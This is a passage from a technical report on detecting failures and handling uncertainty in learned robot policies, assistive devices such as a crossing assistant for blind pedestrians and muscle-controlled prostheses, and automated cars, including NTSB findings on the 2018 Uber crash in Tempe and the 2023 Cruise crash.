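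OpenVLA chose exactly the same arm movement for a reworded instruction as for the original in only 10 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the task set, though most differences were small. The average over rewordings therefore partly describes movements that the robot doesn't make. Averaging also improved separation very little. The average's Brier score beat the constant forecast in only 3 of 12 combinations, by 0.001 or less.

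The other correction applies Platt scaling separately to each of the seven numbers before averaging them. Some of these numbers had up to twice the calibration error of others, and which ones were worst depended on the model and task set. In some cases, separate scaling reduced calibration error by almost 20 per cent compared with a single correction for the average. This method requires labelled attempts from the same tasks, for which Zollo and Zemel used a fifth of their data.

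All of these results come from simulation, mostly under conditions similar to the training data. Zollo and Zemel warn against treating them as evidence that the policies are safe in the real world, where sensors are noisy and hardware breaks. They considered a comparable study on real robots too expensive because it would take thousands of attempts.

### When the policy has no list of options

Many recent policies generate continuous movements instead of choosing from a list of actions. Diffusion policies, for example, refine random noise into a short plan of movements, called an action chunk. Flow-matching policies work similarly. Running such a policy twice on the same image can produce two different plans.

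These policies have a probability density over plans instead of a probability for each option, and a density's value depends on the units. A density of 3 per degree of steering is the same as 172 per radian, so neither figure can serve as a confidence between 0 and 1. For a diffusion policy, even the density is hard to compute, because many sequences of refinements can lead to the same plan. Developers therefore use other signals, such as how unusual the observation is, how widely the possible plans scatter, or how much the plan changes from one moment to the next.

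### Unusual observations

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful examples. They compared several scores and recommended one based on likelihood. A second network converts each observation (image features and the robot's own position) into a list of numbers. For familiar observations, these numbers resemble independent draws from a standard bell curve. The score is the sum of their squares. With 100 numbers, the score is usually near 100, and if an unusual image doubles them all, it rises to about 400.

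The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold that varies during the task. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful rollouts, so it limits only false alarms. Xu and colleagues used 2,000 rollouts for the simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and 50 for tasks on a real two-armed robot, which folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They made some tests harder by moving the camera, crumpling the towel or using one in a new colour.

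They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. An alarm that always or never sounds gets 50 per cent. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. These figures are optimistic, because a developer has to choose a score before knowing which will work best.

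The alarms usually came in less time than a successful rollout takes, but not necessarily before the damage. In the published examples, the alarm sounds when the square slips out of the gripper or when both arms drop a hammer. That is early enough to save time on a failed task, but too late to protect someone from the falling hammer.

New conditions also caused many false alarms. On the real robot, thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful rollout. Calibrating separately for each new condition helped, but a developer can do this only after learning about the change and collecting successful rollouts under it. Xu and colleagues add that many successes under new conditions were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. They also found that the learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple information, such as whether the gripper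 was open, and less on the images.

### Unusual observations and scattered plans

Unfamiliar conditions don't always lead to failure, so FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), predicts failure only when two warning signs appear together. One is an unusual observation. To detect it, a small network is trained on observations from successful rollouts to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network's errors are small on similar observations and tend to be larger on new ones.

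The other sign is that the policy's plans for the same observation vary widely. FIPER measures this with entropy because variance can mislead when there are several good options. Suppose half the plans steer 20 degrees left around a bollard and half steer 20 degrees right. The variance is 400. If the plans are instead spread evenly across that range, the variance drops to 133, although many of them lead into the bollard. With the angles sorted into 16 bins, entropy is 1 bit for the two clear options and 4 bits for the even spread, so it correctly ranks the even spread higher.

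FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block) and two tasks with real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They set the thresholds from 50 successful rollouts in simulation and 10 on real robots.

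| Rule and threshold | Failures caught | False alarms among successes | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, separate quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum duration |
| Both signs, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signs, constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either sign, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The first row is the headline result, but the proof of a limited false-alarm rate doesn't cover its threshold. That threshold limits the rate at each moment separately, and a successful robot has many chances to exceed it during a long rollout. The conformal thresholds in the next two rows do have a guarantee. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target rates from 1 to 10 per cent, so the guarantee would allow 5.5 per cent false alarms on average, but the actual rates were more than twice that.

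This doesn't contradict the theorem. The tests included successes under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same rollouts to train the novelty network and set the thresholds, although the proof requires separate data, and they had too few rollouts for the strictest target rates.

In their comparison, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the likelihood score from FAIL-Detect. But they chose the settings for every method by its performance on the same five tasks, so results on a new task may be worse. FIPER's accuracy varied from 66 per cent on block sorting to 96 per cent on chair pushing.

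### Changes from one plan to the next

A policy may be about to fail if its successive plans keep disagreeing. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes STAC, a method first published in 2024 that measures this disagreement where the plans overlap. If a policy plans 16 movements but carries out only 8 before planning again, the last 8 movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one.

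Two individual plans can differ by chance, for example because one passes the bollard on the left and the other on the right. STAC therefore draws many plans each time and compares the two distributions over the overlapping moments. It adds up the differences since the start of the task:

score = Σ D(old plans, new plans)

where D is a measure of the distance between two distributions. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful rollouts.

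In a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, STAC caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of successes. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the alarm came after an average of 14.7 seconds. The policy succeeded in 41 per cent of these unfamiliar cases, but a detector that measured how much the policy's image features differed from those in successful rollouts raised an alarm in every case.

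STAC's good results may depend partly on the length of the rollouts. Suppose the score rises by 1 at every step, the alarm threshold is 120, successful rollouts last about 100 steps and failed ones continue to a limit of 200. Every failure then triggers an alarm at step 120, even though the plans changed no more than in successful rollouts, so a timer would work just as well. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores from the start of a rollout works much better when failures last longer than successes, and concluded that this method detects failures mainly by their length. Xu and colleagues likewise found that STAC usually raised an alarm only after the average successful rollout would have finished.

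STAC also takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step with 256 plans, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their likelihood score. In the earlier example of the guide approaching a kerb, the user had one second in which to stop, and STAC's computation alone would have taken longer than that.

### Detectors that learn from failures

The detectors described so far need only successful rollouts. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also learns from failures. At each step, it feeds the signals from just before the final layer of a vision-language-action model into a small network trained on labelled rollouts to estimate whether the task will fail. Conformal prediction uses successful rollouts to set a threshold for this estimate at each step.

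Unlike the other methods, SAFE can in principle detect a failure that begins in familiar surroundings with a steady plan, if the model's internal signals differ from those in successful rollouts. But these signals also change with the lighting, the background or the wording of an instruction. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) therefore reruns the policy with distracting objects in the scene, a reworded instruction or both, and adds these rollouts to SAFE's training and calibration data.

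They tested both detectors in simulation and on a real robot arm, using OpenVLA and two versions of another vision-language-action model, π0. Their F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that were right, with recall, the share of failures caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Policy and setting | Alarm every time | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
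| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every setting, but with π0 on the real arm both did worse than an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm scores well because so many of the test rollouts failed. If a share p of rollouts fail, it has precision p, recall 1 and an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). Its score of 0.73 means that about 58 per cent of rollouts failed. If one in 1,000 had failed, it would have scored 0.002. The results are also averages over nine alarm settings, some too sensitive for anyone to use, so a single well-chosen threshold could do better.

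Altering the training conditions doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, as Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge, and the robot may encounter changes unlike any they tried. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real rollouts did better than one trained and calibrated only on a small set of real rollouts. Training in simulation could therefore make failures much easier to collect.

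For π0 on the real arm, SAFECAST used about 100 failed rollouts for training and calibration, while FIPER and STAC needed only 10 successes for their real-robot tests. Failures do little harm when a robot drops a cube on a table, and they can be quick to collect. Xu and colleagues mention an experiment in which a robot reset its own task and collected about 2,000 rollouts in roughly two hours. The guide's developers can't collect failures as easily or safely.

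With only ten successes, the lowest false-alarm rate that a developer can guarantee is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. SAFE and SAFECAST have recorded failures that could help bound the miss rate, but they set their thresholds from successes. The published tests use different tasks and measures, so they don't show which kind of detector catches more failures.

### Going back and trying again

An alarm prevents a failure only if something useful happens next. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, return the robot to an earlier point in the task:

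1. Before use, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, watches videos of the demonstrations and marks safe intermediate moments, such as just after the gripper has closed on an object.
2. The policy converts the images at these moments into features, and the system stores a typical example for each.
3. During the task, the system compares the current features with the stored ones to track which safe moment the robot passed last.
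4. If an alarm sounds, the arm returns to the joint positions from that moment, discards its old plan and tries again.

The alarm measures the average squared difference between the new plan and the previous one over the same future moments. It uses plans the policy already produces, so it needs no extra samples or training. Zheng and colleagues tested the system on six tasks with a real two-armed robot and three in simulation, and report that it substantially improved success rates. In a fridge-closing task, the full system succeeded 70 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent when the stored features were averaged over several demonstrations, perhaps because the average of two good positions may not be a position from which the robot can continue.

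The threshold allows a false alarm on average for about one in 1,000 images from successful rollouts, which sets no useful limit on false alarms per rollout. However, in one task with a cup and a box, the highest values in successful and failed rollouts were far apart, which suggests that false alarms can be rare in practice.

Rewinding restores the position of the arm but not of the objects, so it can help after a missed grasp but not after the robot breaks a glass. Zheng and colleagues also assume that nothing blocks the arm's way back, and for crowded spaces they suggest using a motion planner or retracing the arm's path. The guide has no equivalent, since it can't move its user back to the pavement after a collision.

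### Smooth, consistent and wrong

Most of the failure signals in this section stay low when a robot smoothly moves the wrong object in a familiar scene. The robot's confidence is high, its possible plans are nearly identical and each new plan continues the last.

| Signal | What happens in this case |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the chosen movement | It stays high, so there is no alarm. |
| Unusual observation | There is no alarm until the mistake leads to an unfamiliar scene. |
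| Scatter of plans | The plans agree, so there is no alarm. |
| Change between successive plans | The plans match, so there is no alarm. |
| Internal signals, trained on failures | An alarm is possible if the training data contain similar failures. |
| Video of progress on the task | An alarm is likely if the mistake is visible, but it may come late. |

Agia tested this weakness in simulated tasks with mostly steady failures, where the robot stalled or drifted away from its goal. STAC caught only 44 per cent of the failures. Agia then added a vision-language model that receives a description of the task and a video of the robot so far, and judges whether the task is on course. Together, the two caught 93 per cent of the failures, while the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

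FIPER can miss these failures even when the scene looks strange, because it raises an alarm only if the plans are also scattered. Dropping that requirement causes many more false alarms. Rewind-IL has a similar problem because, as Zheng and colleagues observe, a policy in trouble often keeps producing consistent plans without making progress. Their alarm can catch such a failure when the plan changes, but if it misses that moment, a steady plan won't trigger it later.

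The overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of failures in the test. If STAC catches 99 per cent of erratic failures and 44 per cent of steady ones, it catches about 72 per cent of all failures when the two kinds are equally common, but only about 50 per cent when nine in ten are steady. A developer needs to know the mix for the intended task. A better policy may well have a larger share of steady failures because it moves more smoothly.

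Judging progress from video is the most promising remedy, but it is slow. In Agia's tests, the vision-language model GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, in which time the guide's user would walk about 20 metres. It also needed images from throughout the task, and when given only one, it classified every successful rollout as a failure. Faster models will shorten the delay, but they will still have to wait for evidence that the robot is making no progress, which comes too late if an action does harm at once.

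### What the tests do not measure

Most of these studies count alarms, not the harm an alarm would have prevented. An alarm during a failed rollout counts as a success even if the robot has already dropped the object. Römer and colleagues introduced a measure that gives more credit to earlier alarms, but it measures time from the start of the task, not the time left to prevent harm. Agia states that STAC and the video monitor are meant to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them. Rewind-IL comes closer to measuring the benefit of an alarm because it counts completed tasks, but it doesn't count damage.

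The tests also contain far more failures than a usable product would have. Agia's test on a real robot pushing a chair had 10 successes and 10 failures. Together, STAC and the video monitor caught all 10 failures, after an average of 9.6 seconds, and raised one false alarm. With only 10 failures, the result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent.

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector catches most failures. Suppose a robot fails at 10 of 1,000 tasks and uses FIPER with its most accurate setting. It would catch about 9 of the failures but also interrupt about 350 of the 990 successful tasks, so one alarm in 39 would be justified. With the more cautious conformal band, it would catch 7 failures and interrupt about 160 successful tasks.

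Researchers cause failures on purpose by changing the size of a box or crumpling a towel, because waiting for natural ones takes too long. A long trial would show whether natural failures produce the same signals as staged ones. It would also show whether a threshold set from 10 or 50 successes still works after months of use, when the camera lens is dirty, the gripper is worn and the furniture has moved.

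## Assistive devices: trials and the missing user evidence

The invented guide closely resembles a real system. In *To Veer or Not to Veer* (2017), Diaz, Girgis and colleagues trained a smartphone assistant to help blind pedestrians stay within the crosswalk. Other researchers have used classifiers to control prosthetic hands and to recognise terrain for powered legs. A robot arm can usually stop when an alarm sounds, but stopping one of these devices may endanger a user who is halfway across a road or down a flight of stairs.

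### A crossing assistant trained by sighted people

People who walk without cues tend to go in circles, some only 20 metres across, which is about the length of some street crossings. Diaz Cabrera, whose thesis includes the study, adds that Montreal reportedly had audible signals at only 133 of its 1,875 intersections. Earlier phone apps detected painted stripes, which are often faded or missing. The new assistant learned from sighted people which way to head. It helps the user face the opposite corner and keep walking towards it, but it does not judge whether the road is clear.

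Walkers holding a phone at chest height recorded 215 videos of about 25 seconds each in downtown Montreal. They turned up to 45 degrees to either side of the correct heading, and on the way they sometimes went off course on purpose and corrected themselves, so the recordings include some of the bad positions that ordinary expert data lack. Three experts looked at single frames in random order and chose which of 12 vertical strips contained the goal on the far side. If something hid the goal, they chose the strip where they presumed it was, or "unknown" if they couldn't tell. This is behavioural cloning, except that the labels give the direction an expert recommends instead of the one the walker took, so even a frame from a bad position can have a good label.

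The researchers retrained the last layers of four existing image networks on these labels. To test the networks, they recorded 51 more videos at other intersections, which gave 1,170 frames. Ten new experts labelled each frame at least five times. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the most common label. The researchers also merged the strips into coarser sets, the smallest of which had only "left", "straight", "right" and "unknown".

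| Network | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 8 options | Accuracy, 13 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Xception | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| MobileNet | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Diaz Cabrera considers this performance satisfactory because most wrong predictions were close to the correct strip. With 13 options, Xception was wrong by an average of 1.05 strips. If the camera sees 60 degrees, each strip covers 5 degrees, and an uncorrected error of one strip takes the user about 1.7 metres off course over a 20-metre crossing. With four options, an error of one place is more serious, because the user hears "left" when the correct answer is "straight". These averages also leave out the "unknown" frames.

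When the networks misclassified an "unknown" frame, they most often predicted an extreme veer to the left or right. Diaz Cabrera suspects they learned this from the experts, who chose an edge strip when they couldn't see the goal but could guess which way to turn. Those frames can look like "unknown" frames, which don't show the goal either. A classifier has to learn when to choose "unknown", so it can get this wrong like any other prediction.

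Diaz and colleagues report accuracy and average error but not calibration, so their results don't show whether confidence was lower on the "unknown" frames. A threshold on confidence might have caught some of the extreme veers, and they could have tested this on their existing data. Diaz Cabrera later tried UPMS, the uncertainty method from the same thesis, on simulated lane following but not on the crossing assistant.

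No blind person took part in the evaluation. The researchers built an Android prototype for use with bone-conduction headphones, which leave the ears free for traffic sounds, but left a user study to future work. The 1,170 frames come from only 51 videos, so they are far from independent.

### Choosing a fallback for someone in the road

If the assistant becomes uncertain when its user is already in the road, it can go silent, say "stop" or give its best guess, and each can cause harm.

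Silence is risky because it may already mean that the user is on course. Diaz Cabrera describes an earlier phone app by Paneels and colleagues that used a gyroscope to detect veering. In an outdoor test away from traffic, people walking towards a target 15 metres away veered half as much with the app as without it. The most effective signal was a continuous beep in the ear opposite to the direction of veering, and the crossing assistant uses a continuous beep too. If the beep signals veering, users can't tell whether the assistant is silent because they are on course or because it has lost track of the goal.

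Stopping was the natural fallback for the guide on the pavement, but in the road it leaves the user standing in a traffic lane. The signal may change while they wait, so the time left for a rescue keeps shrinking after the guide has stopped. They also can't rely on drivers to notice that they are blind. The American Council of the Blind reports that, in repeated experiments, displaying a cane prominently at a crosswalk did not make drivers yield significantly more often. Those experiments concerned people waiting to cross, and drivers may well respond differently to someone already in front of them.

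A wrong direction can be worse than either. Suppose a lorry hides the goal when the user is halfway across a 14-metre road. With no instruction, a user who walks the remaining 7 metres 10 degrees off course ends up 1.2 metres to one side. Following an instruction towards the outermost strip, about 27 degrees off course, would take them 3.6 metres to one side, probably outside the crosswalk. At the kerb, the same instruction to turn would do little harm and might bring the goal into view, as long as the user didn't start walking.

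The best fallback therefore depends on where the user is. Waiting at the kerb only delays the user, so the assistant should let them set off only when it is confident. In the road, it could use a gyroscope to keep the user on the last trusted heading for a few seconds, with a distinct sound to show that the camera is no longer guiding them. Gyroscopes need frequent recalibration, as Diaz Cabrera points out, but the drift over a few seconds may be tolerable. This would not help if the classifier was confident but wrong about that heading. Only a trial could show whether people understand the sound in traffic.

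### Rejecting uncertain commands from muscles

A muscle-controlled (myoelectric) prosthesis measures electrical signals from the user's muscles, and a classifier uses them to infer which movement the user intends. The classifier has to output one of the movements in its training data, even if the signal comes from an accidental twitch. With a method called rejection, the device ignores a command if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold.

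*Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error* (Robertson, Englehart and Scheme, 2019) tested seven rejection thresholds with 24 able-bodied people, eight of whom had used muscle-signal control before. Participants wore electrodes on one forearm and moved a cursor by turning the wrist or by opening and closing the hand. They had ten seconds to reach a target and hold the cursor inside it for one second. A support vector machine classified the signals every 16 milliseconds. Each person completed 48 trials without rejection and 48 at each threshold from 0.50 to 0.80.

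In *Toward an Enhanced Understanding of Rejection in Pattern Recognition-Based Myoelectric Control*, a dissertation that includes the same experiment, Robertson (2019) reports that 18.2 per cent of decisions worked against the task without rejection. Robertson attributes about a third of these errors to misclassification or noise and the rest to the users, who often tensed their muscles to brake the cursor when they should have relaxed them. Rejection thresholds above 0.70 cut the error rate by nearly two thirds.

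However, many rejections were needless. At thresholds of 0.65 and above, more than half of the rejected decisions were correct. Thresholds between 0.60 and 0.75 gave the best combination of speed and accuracy. At 0.80, many participants had difficulty with the task and often found that the cursor was sluggish or failed to start. Errors continued to fall as the threshold rose, so a developer who looked only at the error rate would have set the threshold too high for comfortable use.

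A wrongly rejected command delays the cursor by only 16 milliseconds, but a guide that processes five images a second loses 200 milliseconds each time.

The trials without rejection always came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The order of the seven thresholds was random, so the comparison between them is more reliable. In another experiment in the dissertation, rejection made the cursor's path more efficient but did not significantly improve speed, throughput or the share of completed trials. Robertson suggests that the thresholds were too high or that there were too few participants.

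A rejection threshold that works well for one classifier can be useless for another. Robertson and colleagues cite Scheme, Hudgins and Englehart (2013), who used linear discriminant analysis, a simpler classifier, and found that rejection improved control for both able-bodied people and amputees, with best thresholds of 0.97 and 0.90 respectively. With the support vector machine, even 0.80 was too high. The difference between the two groups also suggests that developers can't rely on able-bodied volunteers to set the threshold for the people who will use the device.

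Rejection usually means that the device doesn't move. This is often a sensible fallback for a hand, since the fingers can stay closed around a cup when the motor stops. *A state-based, proportional myoelectric control method* (2014) notes that mistaking rest for an active movement harms usability more than other errors during transitions between movements. Some developers instead repeat the last accepted command so that a long movement isn't interrupted. But if that command was "open", the hand keeps opening and may drop the cup.

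### Confident errors after rejection

*Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* (Shinde, Shete and Mehendale, October 2026) measured the errors that remain after rejection. The study recorded muscle signals from 13 adults without amputations, in three sessions each, while they opened the hand, closed it or bent the wrist. The classifier was right 80.2 per cent of the time on people whose recordings it had not trained on. An earlier version of the test had put parts of the same recordings in both the training and test data, which raised the measured accuracy by 7.7 percentage points.

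The complete system rejected uncertain predictions and then took a majority vote over recent ones.

| Measure | Without rejection or voting | With both |
|---|---|---|
| False actuation (unintended commands) | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| Median delay | 0.60 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| Changes of command per second | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Share of signal windows rejected | 0% | 18.4% |

The system removed three quarters of the false commands but more than tripled the delay. The extra 1.35 seconds may be only annoying for a prosthetic hand, but a pedestrian walks nearly two metres in that time, which is the distance to the kerb in the earlier example. The commands changed only about once every 50 seconds, so the remaining false ones probably came in a few long runs, which majority voting can't remove.

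Shinde and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce the expected calibration error from 0.147 to 0.038, but they report that 7.4 per cent of the signal windows were confidently wrong. Unfamiliar movements were also hard to detect. Given a random untrained movement and a random trained one, the system rates the untrained one as more familiar about a quarter of the time.

These percentages come from recorded signals, so participants could not react to a rejected command. The researchers also connected the system to a 3D-printed arm, which completed 12 of 15 trials on a workbench. They describe the result as a proof of concept, not as evidence of clinical safety.

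More data may not solve the problem of unfamiliar movements. *Big data in myoelectric control* (2024) found that confidence remained extremely high even in models trained on many users. A threshold helped with the trained gestures while rejecting relatively few commands, but untrained gestures still caused false activations. The paper gives the example of a runner who accidentally answers a phone call.

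### Recognising terrain for powered legs

A powered leg has to behave differently on stairs and on level ground. In commercial legs, the user often changes the mode by making a special movement, according to *Relying on more sense for enhancing lower limb prostheses control* (2020). A camera could recognise the stairs and change the mode automatically, but a badly timed change can disturb the user's balance.

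*Environmental Context Prediction for Lower Limb Prostheses With Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhong, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision system that predicts the terrain ahead for several future time windows and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The system distinguishes tile, brick, concrete, grass, stairs up and stairs down, and the control decision takes the uncertainty into account, according to Tech Briefs. Seven able-bodied people and one person with a below-knee amputation supplied the data (Zhong, *Lower Limb Prostheses Environmental Context Dataset*).

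The researchers said that the system worked well for people whose data it had not trained on, but that nobody had yet tested it in a robotic device (NC State, 2020). Testing without a device was common at the time. *Review of control strategies for lower-limb exoskeletons to assist gait* (2021) found few studies of terrain recognition for prostheses and exoskeletons, and most of those tested the recognition without connecting it to a device's controller. Such tests can measure how often the prediction is wrong, but not how often a wrong prediction makes someone stumble.

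Classifiers can also perform poorly on new users. *Lower limb prosthetic users' activity classification through real-world inertial sensing* (2026) used a motion sensor on the prosthesis to classify terrain, so that clinicians could see how patients use their legs. Accuracy on people outside the training data ranged from 22.4 to 71.7 per cent. In one evaluation, about half of the predictions of flat ground were wrong. Such errors can distort a clinical record, and could cause a fall if the same classifier controlled the prosthesis.

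When a terrain classifier is uncertain, the leg can't simply stop mid-step. It could stay in its current mode and let the user switch modes with a special movement, but this works only if the warning reaches the user before the stairs do. Another approach is to make the leg rely less on recognising terrain. In *Unified Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis*, a single control system handled walking, stairs and the transitions between them. Three amputees also used it to walk over artificial rough ground with bumps 20 to 80 millimetres high, while the ankle adapted to the slope. Three people are too few to establish safety, but the trial tested the complete leg rather than just a prediction.

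### What carries over to a guide

Only the crossing assistant learns by imitation. The other classifiers learn to recognise what the user wants to do or what the ground is like.

| System | What the classifier predicts | Learns by imitation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing assistant (Diaz and colleagues) | The direction an expert would recommend | Yes | Sighted walkers and experts |
| Muscle-controlled cursor (Robertson and colleagues) | The movement the user intends | No | 24 able-bodied people |
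| Muscle-controlled arm (Shinde and colleagues) | The movement the user intends | No | 13 people without amputations |
| Vision system for a powered leg (Zhong and colleagues) | The terrain ahead | No | 7 able-bodied people and 1 amputee |

The muscle-control experiments still have practical lessons for the guide. Its developers should set the threshold for their own classifier while the intended users are controlling or following the device. They should also count the correct instructions that the threshold blocks and measure the delay it adds.

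The safety benefit is less likely to carry over because a person moving a cursor knows where they want it to go and can see at once when it moves the wrong way. This lets them act as both expert and supervisor, correcting confident errors that rejection misses. A blind pedestrian uses the assistant because they can't see the goal. They may notice traffic noise or the slope of the road, but they may have no reason to object to a smooth, confident instruction in the wrong direction.

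People may also respond differently to uncertainty than to rejection. In Robertson's experiments, a rejected command produced no movement, and participants were not told a probability. At most thresholds, they made much the same errors as they did without rejection. In another experiment in the dissertation, rejection did not change how people learned to use the controller. These results are mildly reassuring, since rejection could have made users careless, but the sessions were short and the errors were harmless.

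A blind pedestrian who hears "not sure" might stop, turn their head to find the goal, or continue because the last five warnings were false. A stated confidence of 80 per cent may be even harder to use while walking, because the pedestrian still doesn't know which way to go or what happens in the other 20 per cent of cases.

Researchers could study these reactions without exposing anyone to traffic. Blind participants could cross a marked road on a closed course, with a mobility instructor within arm's reach, while the assistant became uncertain at chosen moments. Some participants would hear "stop", others a separate warning sound, and others a few more seconds of guidance along the last trusted heading. The researchers could measure how far each person strayed, how long they stayed in the road and whether they still reacted after several false alarms. They should also include confident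 wrong instructions without warning, to see how often participants notice the error.

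## Cars on public roads: what investigations and recalls show

After a serious crash, investigators can often examine an automated car's recorded data. Their reports can show which objects the car detected, how it classified them and what it did next, but they rarely include the classifier's confidence. Most of the evidence below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls.

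### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

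The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it usually assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
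|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

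At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have covered about 7 metres between the second row and the impact. If the software had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, it would have used her observed speed and could have predicted that she would cross the road. Instead, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history each time it changed her label.

The software capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. At the recorded speed of about 72 km/h, a full stop within these limits takes about 42 metres. The car was that far from the point of impact roughly 2.2 seconds before the collision, about a second before the software first predicted that she would be squarely in the car's path.

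Even then the car did not brake hard, because it was designed to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to act. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay, and the operator got no alert when it began. By the end of the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in such cases the car was designed only to give an alert and slow down gradually. It was still travelling at about 63 km/h just before it hit her.

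The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and criticised the company for disabling the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The published timeline contains no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the classifier was overconfident. "Vehicle" may have scored only 0.51 to 0.49 for "other" each time. But the path prediction used only the highest-scoring label and discarded the evidence gathered under the previous one, much as if the new label were certain. Calibrating the classifier would not have corrected this, because the path prediction, as described, didn't use the classifier's confidence.

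The label changes were a warning sign. A monitor could have counted them and raised an alarm, much as the robot monitors described earlier compare successive plans. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. This is probably the better remedy, because the car can then detect that an object is moving towards its lane without identifying it.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of stop

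On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its lane. The taxi stopped briefly, then drove on about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's inquiry into the crash and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

Before the crash, the taxi had correctly classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, a Nissan. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the taxi's planning didn't account for what would happen if they collided. The taxi predicted that neither would enter its lane. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did.

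After that, the taxi classified her only intermittently. It began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at about 30 km/h. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided this collision either. The taxi's later movement is therefore better evidence of a harmful perception error:

1. The taxi detected that it had hit something. To work out where, it used its most recent tracking data.
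2. The lidar sensors used for this could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore gave the wrong position, and the software registered a side impact instead of a frontal one.
3. For a side impact, the software chose to stop in the outermost lane, which could mean moving first. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.
4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map made the position seem unacceptable, so it drove on.

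The taxi reached 12 km/h. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The software triggered an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the first contact because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which it treated as a malfunction. It had not recognized that a person was under the car.

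Cruise's software located the pedestrian incorrectly. Its changing labels mattered less than those in Tempe because, after a collision, it treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, including unclassified ones.

Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback because it clears the traffic lane, but it is dangerous if someone may be under the car. Suppose moving with someone underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane unnecessarily. By Grimmett and colleagues' rule for weighing errors, the car should then move only if the probability that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. Tracking data based on one visible leg could hardly justify that much certainty. The published analysis gives no probability for the side impact, and Cruise blacked out much of the description of the collision software, so it isn't clear whether the software estimated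 one.

### Tesla: a car that has to notice its own poor vision

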